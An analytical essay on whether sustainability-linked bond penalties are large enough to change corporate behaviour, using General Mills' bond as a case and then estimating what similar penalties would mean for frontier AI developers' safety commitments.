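Banks charge issuers an underwriting fee to sell their bonds. In *Financial Incentives for US Corporate Green Bonds*, Kyuri Kim (2025) studied 103 dollar-denominated linked bonds that 66 companies sold between 2019 and mid-2024. Kim found that fees were about 1.5% lower and yields about 50 bp lower than on ordinary bonds. If the 1.5% is a share of the amount raised, as Kim's figures for green bonds suggest, the issuer of a $500 million bond would save $7.5 million in fees, more than General Mills' maximum penalty. The lower yield would save another $25 million over ten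 years.

Both estimates look too high. Banks usually charge well under 1% of the principal to sell an investment-grade bond, so most such issuers could not save 1.5% even if the bank charged nothing. The yield estimate is also larger than any from studies that compare linked bonds with the same company's ordinary debt. Differences between the companies probably explain much of both results.

Kyuri Kim also finds that experienced issuers of linked bonds get larger fee discounts than newcomers, and argues that committing to an outcome reduces underwriters' risk. Another possible explanation is that repeat issuers are better known and their bonds are easier to sell. The result still suggests that a company's fees don't get worse after its first linked bond, even if its yield discount shrinks.

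### What a public miss costs

A large company is unlikely to change its plans to save $1.25 million a year. The best argument that a step-up can still influence it is that the interest is only a small part of what the company loses by missing a target. The step-up makes the miss a verified event on a known date, and the embarrassment could hurt the company far more than the extra interest.

A missed target could cost shareholders more than the penalty even if the share price fell only slightly. The median linked bond in Berrada and colleagues' share-price sample equals 2.7% of the issuer's market value. At that ratio, a company with a $500 million bond would be worth about $18.5 billion. If a public miss lowered its share price by just 0.1%, shareholders would lose $18.5 million, nearly three times General Mills' maximum penalty. The argument is plausible but very hard to check. Shares routinely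 move by much more than 0.1% in a day, so the effect would be hard to detect even in a study of several dozen misses.

Reputational damage would also make the signal more credible, because it adds to the cost of missing the target. If the gain from the label were $4 million, a reputational loss of about $3.4 million on top of the maximum penalty would be enough to deter the uncommitted company. If the gain were $15.5 million, the reputational loss would have to be about $33 million.

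Research on ESG ratings gives some evidence of what signalling is worth in money. In *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?*, Fabisik, Ryf and colleagues studied American companies whose ratings fell because two rating firms changed their methods. Spreads on these companies' traded loans rose by 25% compared with those of companies that were not downgraded, and greater default risk did not explain the rise. On a loan with a spread of 200 bp, that is an extra 50 bp, twice the usual step-up. An earlier version of the research, by Schäfer (2023), finds that the effect extends to new loans, so a downgrade can raise what a company pays to borrow.

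This is good evidence that a company's standing on sustainability can be worth more than 25 bp. It is weaker evidence about the effect of missing a target, because a rating covers the whole company while a bond target covers one or two indicators. The downgrades also came from new rating methods rather than from anything the companies had done. That makes the investors' reaction easier to isolate, but less like their reaction to a missed target.

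*The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) finds that investors demand a higher return from companies that deceive them about emissions. This premium may not apply to a company that reports missing its target and pays the step-up, because it has not deceived anyone. If anything, the result suggests that disclosing a miss costs a company less than hiding it.

Not all supporters of these bonds believe that missing a sustainability target does much damage to an issuer's reputation. In *Jakob Thomä… in defence of sustainability-linked bonds*, Thomä writes that the usual consequence is a little bad press and perhaps a critical social media post from a campaign group. Thomä likes the step-up because it adds a financial penalty to a reputational one that barely matters.

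Some of the embarrassment of missing a target would occur without the bond. General Mills already had a public emissions goal for 2030, and falling behind would have drawn criticism regardless of its bonds' terms. The bond should be credited only with the additional damage to the company's reputation. That damage may be shrinking as public retreats become more common. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports that leading banks are weakening their climate policies and in some cases withdrawing them. A company that misses a target by a few points now looks less unusual than it would have in 2021.

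### Which gains have a price

Researchers have put numbers on some of these gains, but the largest numbers are the least reliable. For a $500 million ten-year bond, they come to:

| Possible gain | Estimate in money | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label discount | About $0.6 million over ten years | Same-day comparisons, but few bonds |
| Lower underwriting fee | $7.5 million | Larger than the entire fee on most investment-grade bonds |
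| Higher share price at issue | About $124 million | No comparison with sales of ordinary bonds |
| Access to more investors | None | Order books without a comparison |
| ECB eligibility | None | Ordinary bonds have it too |
| Reputation | None for the bond itself | Loan spreads after ESG downgrades |

Berrada and colleagues find that issuers' shares beat their national market by 0.67% on average between the day of the sale and five trading days later. For a company worth $18.5 billion, a gain of that size is 18 times General Mills' maximum penalty. If the bond caused even a tenth of the rise, reputation would matter more to shareholders than the penalty. But companies may choose to sell bonds when business is going well, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with the label.

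### What the fall in issuance implies

Companies' own choices also indicate what the label is worth. De Witte reports that issuance of sustainability-linked bonds in the European Union has fallen by more than two-thirds since 2021. In 2025, these bonds made up about 0.8% of the money EU issuers raised through bonds, compared with 15.8% for green bonds. A general loss of interest in sustainable debt can't explain this gap.

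If a linked bond still saved a company $15.5 million, few finance directors would turn it down to avoid paying for an outside opinion and a yearly check. The decline suggests that most companies now expect the gain from the label to be barely above its cost, or below it. GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* reports market participants as saying that investors had lost interest in the bonds, that issuers were losing interest too, and that the bonds, unlike green bonds, brought no pricing benefit.

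The gain may have been real but temporary. If investors mainly reward a company's first linked bond, the company has less reason to sell a second, and the market shrinks as fewer first-time issuers remain. Issuing may also have become riskier, since a company with a weak target now risks an accusation of greenwashing that it might have escaped in 2021.

The lemons problem could also have contributed to the fall in issuance, which fits Djellil Bouzidi's warning, quoted in Euromoney, that the market would collapse if it carried on as it was. But if lemons were the main cause, issuers with demanding targets should have left first, and the Climate Bonds Initiative's limited figures suggest that most of the bonds that disappeared had weak targets.

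## How large a penalty must be to change a company's behaviour

A company receives whatever the label is worth on the day it sells the bond, years before anyone knows whether it will meet the target. After that, its only financial reason to try harder is what it could still lose by missing the target.

### The incentive condition

Berrada and colleagues work out how large the possible loss must be. In their model, a company sells a bond, decides whether to try to meet the target, and repays the bond one period later, plus a penalty if it missed the target.

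| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | What investors pay for the bond |
| F | What the company repays if it meets the target |
| G | The penalty it adds if it misses |
| p₀ | The chance of meeting the target without effort |
| p₁ | The chance of meeting it with effort |
| f | The cost of the effort, due at the start |
| R | The interest rate for the period |

Without effort, the company misses with probability 1 − p₀, so it expects to repay F + G(1 − p₀). In today's money, the bond leaves it with:

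B − [F + G(1 − p₀)] ÷ (1 + R)

With effort, it is less likely to pay the penalty but bears the cost f:

B − [F + G(1 − p₁)] ÷ (1 + R) − f

Effort pays if it leaves the company with more money. B and F are the same in both cases, so they cancel, and the condition becomes:

G × (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 + R) > f

The discounted penalty, times the rise in the chance of success, must exceed the cost of the effort. Rearranging gives the break-even penalty:

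break-even penalty = f × (1 + R) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a company can invest $400,000 to raise its chance of meeting a target from 20% to 80%, and the interest rate is 5%. The penalty for missing the target must exceed $700,000 to make the investment worthwhile. If the same investment raises the chance by only 20 percentage points, the penalty must exceed $2.1 million. The penalty must therefore be much larger when the company's efforts make little difference, either because the target is easy anyway or because the result depends mostly on luck.

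The yield discount does not affect this condition. Investors who care about the environment may pay more for the bond, which raises B, but the company keeps that money whether or not it makes the effort. A saving of $15.5 million, the larger estimate for General Mills' bond, would therefore not have changed the company's financial incentive to cut emissions.

A company that plans to sell more of these bonds is a partial exception, because missing its target could cost it the discount on the next one. At the best estimate of the label discount, this extra penalty would be only about $0.6 million on another $500 million bond.

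The model also helps explain why the label discount is so small. If the penalty is too low to make the company try to cut emissions, investors who care about emissions gain nothing from the label and should not pay extra for it. We would expect a discount of 1 to 2 bp if investors doubted that the step-up changes much, but also if they did not care about emissions.

Berrada and colleagues show that lowering the coupon when a company meets its target gives it the same incentive as raising the coupon by the same amount when it misses. An option to repay early can weaken either incentive, so they suggest adding the full discounted penalty to the early repayment price.

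### What General Mills' penalty could pay for

Discounted at 5%, the penalty on General Mills' bond was $4.8 million in 2021 money. If, as before, effort would have cut the company's chance of missing the target from 39% to 14%, the penalty justified spending up to $1.2 million across the whole company to meet it.

This is fairly typical. The discounted penalty averages 0.88% of principal in Berrada and colleagues' sample, so the same 25-point improvement would justify spending 0.22% of principal.

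The step-up that General Mills' bond would have needed depends on the cost of the effort and how much it helps:

| Cost of the effort | Raises the chance of success by 25 points | By 50 points | From 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 21 bp | 11 bp | 5 bp |
| $5 million | 105 bp | 53 bp | 26 bp |
| $20 million | 420 bp | 210 bp | 105 bp |

The actual step-up of 25 bp was enough to justify a $1 million project, but not a $5 million one, even if the project raised the chance of meeting the target from zero to 100%. The significant transformation of plants that ISS ESG expected would surely have cost more than $5 million.

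The model treats the manager and the company as one, which probably overstates the incentive, because no executive personally pays the extra $1.25 million a year. ISS ESG notes that executives' variable pay at General Mills already depends partly on sustainability objectives, although it found no details. The person who approves a project could easily care more about losing part of a bonus than about a small rise in the company's interest bill.

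### The penalty per tonne

The penalty can also be compared with the price of carbon. The target required General Mills to emit about 157,000 tonnes a year less than in 2020. The penalty for missing it was $1.25 million a year, or about $8 for each of those tonnes.

That is low by most standards. Power stations and factories in the European Union have mostly paid between €60 and €90 a tonne for emission allowances since 2022, and California's allowances have cost roughly $30. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. To match a carbon price of $75, General Mills' bond would have needed a step-up of about 235 bp, which would have more than doubled its coupon.

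The company's decision depends on the cost of its own cheapest emissions cuts, which varies a lot. Burning natural gas emits about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units, so a penalty of $8 a tonne is like a 42-cent rise in the price of that much gas. American factories typically pay $4 or more for it. Gas prices often rise by more than that 42 cents within a few months. An increase of about a tenth or less gives a factory little reason to replace a boiler, and General Mills' emissions from fuel did not fall.

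Renewable energy certificates can be much cheaper. One certificate covers a megawatt-hour of electricity, and generating that much on the average American grid emits roughly 0.4 tonnes. Avoiding the penalty would therefore justify paying up to about $3 for a certificate. Over the past decade or so, certificates that American companies buy voluntarily have sold for between under $1 and about $7. At times, then, buying enough of them to meet the target would have cost less than the penalty. A 25 bp step-up may therefore lead a company to buy certificates but not to change how it makes its products.

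The $8 figure also assumes that General Mills would have kept its emissions down for as long as it would otherwise have paid the higher coupon. But the bond's target applied only to fiscal 2025, so a company that bought certificates for that one year would have avoided the whole $6.875 million in extra interest, or $44 a tonne before discounting.

The incentive is stronger still for a company that is just short of its target. If General Mills had been heading for a 19% cut, it would have needed to cut only another 15,000 tonnes to avoid the entire penalty.

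| What the company still has to cut | If it must keep the cut for 5.5 years | If it cuts in the test year only |
|---|---|---|
| The full 21% | $8 a tonne | $44 a tonne |
| The last 2 percentage points | $84 a tonne | $460 a tonne |
| Nothing, because it has already met the target | $0 | $0 |

A step-up of 25 bp can therefore give a company a strong reason to close a small gap to its target, even by temporary means. It gives the company only a weak reason to begin a large program and no reason to exceed the target, which General Mills did.

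How much a penalty rewards each tonne of emissions cut depends heavily on timing. General Mills ended fiscal 2025 with emissions across its whole value chain 14% below their 2020 level. ESG Dive (2026) reports that they had been 19% below it a year earlier. Under a bond with a 15% target for these emissions, closing the gap of about 127,000 tonnes for a year would have been worth $54 a tonne. But the full cut of 1.9 million tonnes would have been worth only about 65 cents a tonne for each year the company maintained it, too little to fund many emissions cuts on farms.

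### Whether issuers cut their emissions

These calculations suggest that the usual step-up should have little effect, but Berrada and colleagues find that companies improve faster after issuing a sustainability-linked bond. They compare 100 companies that issued one by February 2022 with thousands of other listed companies. They use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the other companies' change after the issue date from the issuers' change, so that a trend common to both groups cancels out.

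The main measure is emissions intensity, which is Scope 1 and 2 emissions divided by revenue. After the debt was issued, intensity fell about 6 percentage points a year faster at issuers than at other companies. The difference was about 7 points when the researchers counted only bonds with environmental targets and compared each company with its own past. The average company's intensity falls by about 6% a year, so it fell roughly twice as fast at issuers. The 7-point estimate has a statistical range of about 2 to 12 points.

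Berrada and colleagues infer that the incentive condition seems to hold for the average issuer, and conclude that these bonds are more than a greenwashing tool. If they are right, the per-tonne comparison is misleading, perhaps because companies can make more cheap emissions cuts than outsiders think.

However, these companies' total emissions did not clearly fall. When each company is compared with its own past, issuers' emissions after the sale are about 3% higher relative to other companies', with a range from roughly 10% lower to almost 20% higher. The yearly change in total emissions is 1 point better for issuers. Neither difference is statistically significant.

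The simple averages show where the difference comes from:

| Average yearly change | Issuers, after the issue | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per dollar of revenue | −13% | −5% |
| Total emissions | −3% | −2% |

Most of the gap in intensity must come from revenue, which evidently grew faster at the issuers. A company that produces more without emitting more has made progress, and many sustainability-linked bonds set targets for intensity. But revenue can also grow because prices rise. A power company that doubles its price and sells the same amount of electricity halves its emissions per dollar of revenue without changing its plants.

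Price rises are a plausible explanation here, because utilities and makers of basic materials issued 36% of the bonds in the sample, and energy and commodity prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. The regressions allow for differences between years and between industries or companies, but not for a boom that affected particular industries in particular years. Berrada and colleagues adjust for this in one of their tests of bond prices. The same adjustment here would show how much of the 7 points would remain.

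Plans that companies made before the sale are another possible explanation. Comparing each company with its own past removes lasting differences between companies, such as size or industry, but a company may choose to issue a bond when it already expects its emissions to fall. In a study like this one, General Mills would look like a great success for the bond, even though it signed wind contracts before issuing it.

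Berrada and colleagues find no sign that issuers were already improving faster before they issued. This result rules out some kinds of selection, but the check cannot detect a plan whose results only appear later, such as a contract with an unbuilt wind farm. The check is also fairly coarse, since it compares the year before the issue with all earlier years combined.

The size of the penalty is another reason to doubt that the step-up alone explains the result. The median issuer in the study emits about 820,000 tonnes a year. If the faster fall in intensity were a real cut in emissions, it would amount to roughly 160,000 tonnes over three years. The average bond in Kölbel and Lambillon's sample has a penalty of about $1 million a year, or between $6 and $7 for each of those tonnes. The typical issuer would therefore need a large supply of cuts that cost less than this and that it would not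 have made anyway. That is possible if most of the cuts came from certificates, but it would be surprising across so many industries.

Issuers with more than one bond improved about 10 points faster than other companies, while those with a single bond improved only about 3 points faster, which is not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups of issuers is only borderline significant. It fits the idea that companies respond to the penalty, because a company with several bonds has more to lose. But companies with large investment programs also borrow more often, so the investment could explain the faster improvement. A better test would compare the improvement of issuers with larger and smaller step-ups, and Berrada and colleagues do not report one.

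Reputation could also make the condition hold when the step-up is far too small by itself. If a public miss would cost the company an additional amount L, the condition becomes:

(G + L) × (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 + R) > f

If L is large, companies would make the effort even with a step-up close to zero, and the bond would work because it sets a date and requires a verified result. The emissions data cannot be used to separate G from L, so even a real improvement would not show that 25 bp is enough. Emissions did not fall similarly after linked loans, but that doesn't separate G from L either, because loans usually have both smaller penalties and less publicity.

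The 7-point result is reasonable evidence that issuers' emissions per dollar of revenue fell faster after they issued the debt, but weak evidence that the penalty caused this.

### Why penalties stay small

A 25 bp penalty may be too small to change a company's behaviour, but Lefournier (2023) argues in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that neither companies nor investors want a larger one.

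Suppose a ten-year bond has a step-up of 200 bp for the last four years, and the company has an even chance of missing its target. Missing it would add an average of 80 bp a year over the bond's life, so a fair starting yield is 40 bp below normal. Averaged over the ten years, the company pays 40 bp less than normal if it succeeds and 40 bp more if it fails. On $500 million, it saves or loses $2 million a year, and on average it gains nothing.

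A company that loses the gamble also gets bad publicity. Lefournier adds that the company is unlikely to receive the full 40 bp, because investors will expect it to do whatever is necessary to avoid such a large penalty. They will therefore consider a miss unlikely and pay little for the step-up.

Investors have their own objections. They earn the normal yield on average but take more risk, and the issuer can influence the outcome. They may also dislike being seen to profit when the issuer misses its target.

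A few basis points (bp) matter more to investors than to issuers. Lefournier points out that an asset manager who falls 5 bp behind competitors could lose a client, whereas a company that saved 5 bp on all its debt would hardly notice. In his example, that saving would lower the overall cost of capital of a company that is 80% debt-financed from 5.60% to 5.56%.

In Lefournier's view, the market has therefore settled on small step-ups and easy targets. Holcim's combination of a large step-up and a late test also seems common. Ul Haq and Doumbia, cited by Lefournier, found that bonds with higher step-ups tend to have later target dates.

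Parts of this argument are overstated. To show how weak the incentive is, Lefournier takes a bond with a 25 bp step-up, an even chance of a miss and the same dates, and calculates a yield discount of 5 bp, or €50,000 a year on €100 million. But the issuer gets that discount whether or not it meets the target, so the discount doesn't affect its incentive. The incentive is the difference between what the issuer pays if it misses the target and what it pays if it meets it, which in this example is 10 bp, or €100,000 a year. This is twice what Lefournier suggests, though still small.

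Investors may also be less reluctant than he thinks. They already accept large step-ups after credit downgrades and may even overpay for the usual sustainability step-up, but neither shows that they would welcome one of 200 bp for a missed emissions target.

It is fair for investors to pay less for a step-up that they expect the company to avoid, and in Berrada and colleagues' model this lower price is the correct one. A company that meets its target never pays the penalty, so it loses nothing if investors gave it little credit for the step-up.

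The stronger reason penalties are small is that investors pay companies too little to accept larger ones. A penalty big enough to change a company's plans commits it to spending f, which it would otherwise have kept. A company that cares only about profit will agree to this only if investors pay enough extra for the bond to cover f. At a label discount of 1 to 2 bp, they pay about $0.6 million extra over ten years on a bond the size of General Mills', so such a company would not commit to an effort that costs more than that. The discount affects how large a penalty a company will accept before the sale, but not how hard it tries afterwards.

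Companies that intend to work toward their targets anyway could still offer a large step-up to signal that intention. Few do, which fits Lefournier's view that issuers fear the small chance of a large, public loss.

Lefournier suggests a different bond, whose coupon starts at the normal yield and can only fall, with a target chosen by independent authorities. This removes the issuer's fear of a penalty without weakening the incentive. But investors would then earn less if the company met its target, and Lefournier expects very few of them to buy such a bond. In practice, he advises avoiding sustainability-linked bonds altogether.

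### When a fine becomes a price

One experiment suggests that a penalty that is too small might be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centers roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. Little changed at the four centers that never had a fine.

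The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late until they learned from the fine that the consequences were mild.

The guilt explanation probably applies only weakly to companies. A finance director already compares costs and benefits, and the company has not inconvenienced the bondholders who receive the step-up. Employees who care about the climate may feel differently, but they rarely decide whether the company buys a new boiler.

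The information explanation transfers better. A company that misses a voluntary target cannot be sure how customers, campaigners and investors will react. With a step-up, it owes a modest sum for the miss and can say that it has paid what it agreed to pay. Some market commentators already take this view. When Public Power Corporation missed its target, Euromoney ran the headline "An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work". The European Central Bank also still accepts bonds after a miss.

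There are also good reasons to think the effect is smaller for companies. The parents paid a fine instead of apologising, but a company that pays a step-up must still publish the fact that it missed its target, and still faces the same regulators and customers. The step-up may even draw attention to a miss that few people would otherwise have noticed.

Berrada and colleagues' data don't show whether issuers treated the step-up as permission to miss their targets. If they did, their total emissions should have risen compared with those of other companies. The estimate is a 3% rise, but its range also includes a real cut.

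A second study by the same economists, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), suggests that a very small payment can lower performance, while a larger one raises it. Students at the University of Haifa answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who received only a fixed fee got about 28 right on average. Those who also earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer got about 23, and those who earned one or three shekels for each got between 34 and 35.

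Companies may not respond as students do, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on bond issuers. But if a company treats the step-up as the price of missing its target, that price should at least reflect the harm. General Mills's step-up worked out at about $8 a tonne, roughly a twenty-fourth of the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the damage.

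## What penalties of this size would mean for a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer can borrow far more than a food company, so the usual step-up would cost it more. On $10 billion of debt, 25 bp costs $25 million a year, twenty times what General Mills would have paid. A 10 bp loan ratchet on the same amount costs $10 million a year. These sums are still small for the largest developers, and some of them have too little debt in their own names for the penalties to be even that large.

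### What the developers earn and owe

OpenAI gets most of its outside money from shareholders. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and it was raising more equity at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It needs the money because its operating loss for the quarter was over $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

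OpenAI's bank credit is small by comparison. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises* describes a $4 billion revolving credit facility that OpenAI arranged in 2024, with an option to add $2 billion. In July 2026, Bank of America extended OpenAI a $520 million credit line, enough to make the bank one of the company's largest lenders, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026).

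Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has even less need to borrow. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists $122 billion of cash and short-term investments. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, Anthropic was finalizing a $15 billion revolving credit facility, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October* reports. With about $200 billion on hand, the company has little reason to draw on that facility.

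Anthropic has also issued convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards them as already converted in practice. A step-up on such notes would end when they converted into shares.

SpaceX, which now develops AI models as well as rockets, borrows much more. It began selling $25 billion of bonds with terms of 5 to 30 years, according to Zawya's *SpaceX launches $25bln notes offering for debt repayment, AI expansion*. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* that in October 2026 the company arranged a further $40 billion of private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) to pay for chips and data centers.

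Google and Meta are large, profitable companies with established bond programs. At the end of 2025, Google's parent Alphabet had about $47 billion of long-term debt and annual revenue of about $403 billion. Meta had about $59 billion of debt and $201 billion of revenue. Both have since sold more bonds, so their debts are larger now.

If each developer attached the usual penalty to all of this debt, the cost of a miss would be:

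| Developer | Debt covered | Penalty rate | Cost per year | In proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $4 billion credit line, if fully drawn | 10 bp | $4 million | 0.01% of revenue |
| Anthropic | $15 billion credit line, if fully drawn | 10 bp | $15 million | 0.02% of revenue |
| SpaceX | $65 billion of bonds and private credit | 25 bp | $163 million | At least 3% of the interest on this debt |
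| Alphabet | $47 billion of long-term debt | 25 bp | $116 million | 0.03% of revenue |
| Meta | $59 billion of long-term debt | 25 bp | $147 million | 0.07% of revenue |

The annual revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are four times their latest quarterly revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's quarterly revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, so the company would take in enough to cover its $15 million penalty in about two hours. OpenAI would take in enough to cover its $4 million penalty in under an hour.

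Anthropic would probably pay much less than the table shows. If it draws nothing and a missed target raises the facility fee by 1 bp, as in Trimble's loan, it would pay an extra $1.5 million a year. By comparison, a 1 bp change in the return on $200 billion of savings would raise or lower its income by $20 million a year.

The penalty is largest relative to interest costs at SpaceX. *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the company's most expensive bonds pay 6.65% and the most expensive slice of its private credit will cost as much as 8.75%. Even if all its debt cost 8.75%, the interest would be about $5.2 billion a year, and a 25 bp penalty would add about 3% to that. For General Mills, missing the targets on its bond and loan would have added about 0.5% to its interest costs, because the bond and loan were a small part of its debt.

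Hoffman attributes the 210 bp gap between SpaceX's two top rates to fears about AI. Private credit usually costs more than bonds, so those fears probably don't explain the whole gap. But on $40 billion, 210 bp is $840 million a year, over eight times the cost of a 25 bp step-up. SpaceX therefore has much more to gain by reassuring lenders about the business than by meeting a target worth 25 bp.

### Data-center debt that other companies owe

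Much of the borrowing behind frontier AI doesn't appear in the table, because the developers' suppliers and shareholders owe it. Anthropic will lease chips and networking equipment made by Broadcom from a new company created only to own them, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026). Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are backing the $63 billion deal, according to Bulusu's *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic’s compute usage* (2026). In 2025, Meta's joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl similarly borrowed about $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana.

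A step-up of 25 bp on $63 billion would cost $158 million a year, ten times the largest penalty on Anthropic's own credit line. But the leasing company would owe it, and that company has no say in how Anthropic tests its models. The penalty would influence Anthropic only if the lease passed the extra interest on to Anthropic as higher rent.

OpenAI's suppliers also borrow to provide it with computing power. Oracle used share and bond sales in November 2026 to help fund a contract to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia may guarantee a $250 billion loan for another OpenAI campus. On a loan that size, 25 bp would be $625 million a year, or 1.6% of OpenAI's revenue at its latest rate.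 If the loan goes ahead and the cost is passed on to OpenAI, it is big enough for the company's managers to notice.

Sometimes one developer supports another's debt. Li Dan (李丹), writing for the Chinese finance site Wallstreetcn, describes talks over a $15 billion loan to Nexus Data Centers for a campus in Texas. Anthropic would be the main tenant, and Google would guarantee part of its rent and electricity payments. If a safety clause raised the rent because Anthropic missed a target, Google could end up paying for the increase.

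Even OpenAI's equity is partly funded by debt. Its shareholder SoftBank took out a two-year, $11.9 billion loan to help fund its investment, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Lenders could tie the interest rate on that loan to OpenAI's safety record. If OpenAI missed a target, a 25 bp penalty would cost SoftBank about $30 million a year. SoftBank could press OpenAI to improve its safety record, but it couldn't make OpenAI's decisions itself.

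A more direct approach would be to put the penalty in the contracts for computing power. Tully counts $630 billion of such contracts at Anthropic, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable. A clause that raised the price of the non-cancellable part by 1% after a missed safety target would cost Anthropic $4.4 billion. However, the money would go to the suppliers, which include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. All three develop their own AI models and would profit when a competitor missed its target.

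### Safety terms in shares and loans

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

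These arrangements could matter much more than a step-up, since they involve a board that can delay a model, which a bondholder can't do. But they set no measurable target or deadline, and nobody owes anything if the company falls short. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A safety clause in a loan would cover far less but be harder to reinterpret.

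Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any lender already has such a clause, because loan agreements are often private and borrowers disclose few of the terms.

Banks that lend to AI developers have little reason to insist on a safety-linked penalty. A 10 bp penalty would earn Bank of America at most $520,000 a year on its $520 million credit line to OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg reports that the bank also hopes to advise on the share sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that very large sales typically earn banks hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. A bank hoping for such fees will not want to lose a client over a safety target.

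### What it costs to keep a safety commitment

A penalty changes a developer's decision only if it exceeds the cost of keeping the commitment divided by how much the effort raises the chance of success. Relative to that cost, safety commitments can work with smaller penalties than emissions targets. General Mills' emissions depended partly on sales and the weather, but a developer can decide for itself whether to publish a report or let evaluators in. Its effort can therefore raise the chance of success from near zero to near 100%, so the penalty needs to be little more than the cost.

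The cheapest commitment is to publish a safety report by the day a model goes on sale. If this takes ten people two months, at $1 million a year each including overheads, it costs about $1.7 million, or $2 million with some extra testing. Some developers have missed this deadline. For example, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later.

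Giving outside evaluators access before release could cost as little as $5 million in staff time and computing power if they work while the company runs its own tests. It costs far more if the release has to wait for them.

Reserving computing power for safety research costs even more. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully, or $22.4 billion a year at that rate. Reserving 1% of that for safety research it would not otherwise do would cost $224 million a year. A 25 bp step-up on $10 billion of debt puts $25 million at risk, which is about ten hours of Anthropic's computing spending.

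OpenAI's commitments are roughly similar in size. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing contracts at $750 billion through 2030. If that figure is right, 1% of it would be $7.5 billion.

### What a month's delay might cost

Nobody publishes the cost of delaying a model, but revenue growth gives a rough idea. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, so its monthly revenue was growing by about $0.58 billion each month. If a delay pushed all of that growth back by a month, revenue would be about $0.58 billion lower in every later month, or $6.9 billion lower over a year.

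One model accounts for only part of a company's growth. If a quarter of Anthropic's growth depends on the delayed model, the company loses $1.7 billion of revenue. Anthropic spent 48 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter, and if it saved that much on each dollar of lost revenue, its net loss would be $0.9 billion. But it has to pay for most of its contracted computing capacity whether or not customers use it, so the net loss is probably closer to $1.7 billion. The same method gives about $1.1 billion of lost revenue for OpenAI.

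These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Customers may keep buying the older model while they wait, which would lower the cost of a delay, or move to a competitor for good, which would raise it. $1 billion seems a reasonable round estimate for a month's delay to a major model, though it may be low.

With these costs, the break-even step-up on $10 billion of debt is:

| Commitment | Assumed cost | If the higher rate lasts one year | If it lasts five years |
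|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report on time | $2 million | 2 bp | 0.4 bp |
| Give evaluators access alongside other tests | $5 million | 5 bp | 1 bp |
| Give evaluators access and hold the release for three days | $105 million | 105 bp | 21 bp |
| Reserve 1% of Anthropic's computing for one year | $224 million | 224 bp | 45 bp |
| Delay a major model by a month | $1 billion | 1,000 bp | 200 bp |

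The table assumes that the company pays the penalty if and only if it breaks the commitment. If the effort raised the chance of success by only 50 percentage points, every step-up would have to double. The table also leaves out discounting. At SpaceX's top bond rate of 6.65%, five yearly payments are worth about 4.1 times one payment today, which raises the 21 bp in the third row to just over 25 bp.

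The usual step-up of 25 bp is too small to pay for a substantial delay. On $10 billion of debt, it would come to $125 million over five years, enough for a delay of less than four days. To put $1 billion at risk over the same period, a company with $20 billion of debt would need a step-up of 100 bp, or about 121 bp if the payments are discounted. At 25 bp, it would need $80 billion of debt, more than SpaceX's bonds and private credit combined.

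Competition may be the real obstacle to a delay. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If every developer had the same clause in its debt, a delay would cost each of them less, because customers would have fewer alternatives. The break-even penalty would then be lower, but many lenders would have to agree to use the clause.

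### Whether 25 basis points could enforce the cheap commitments

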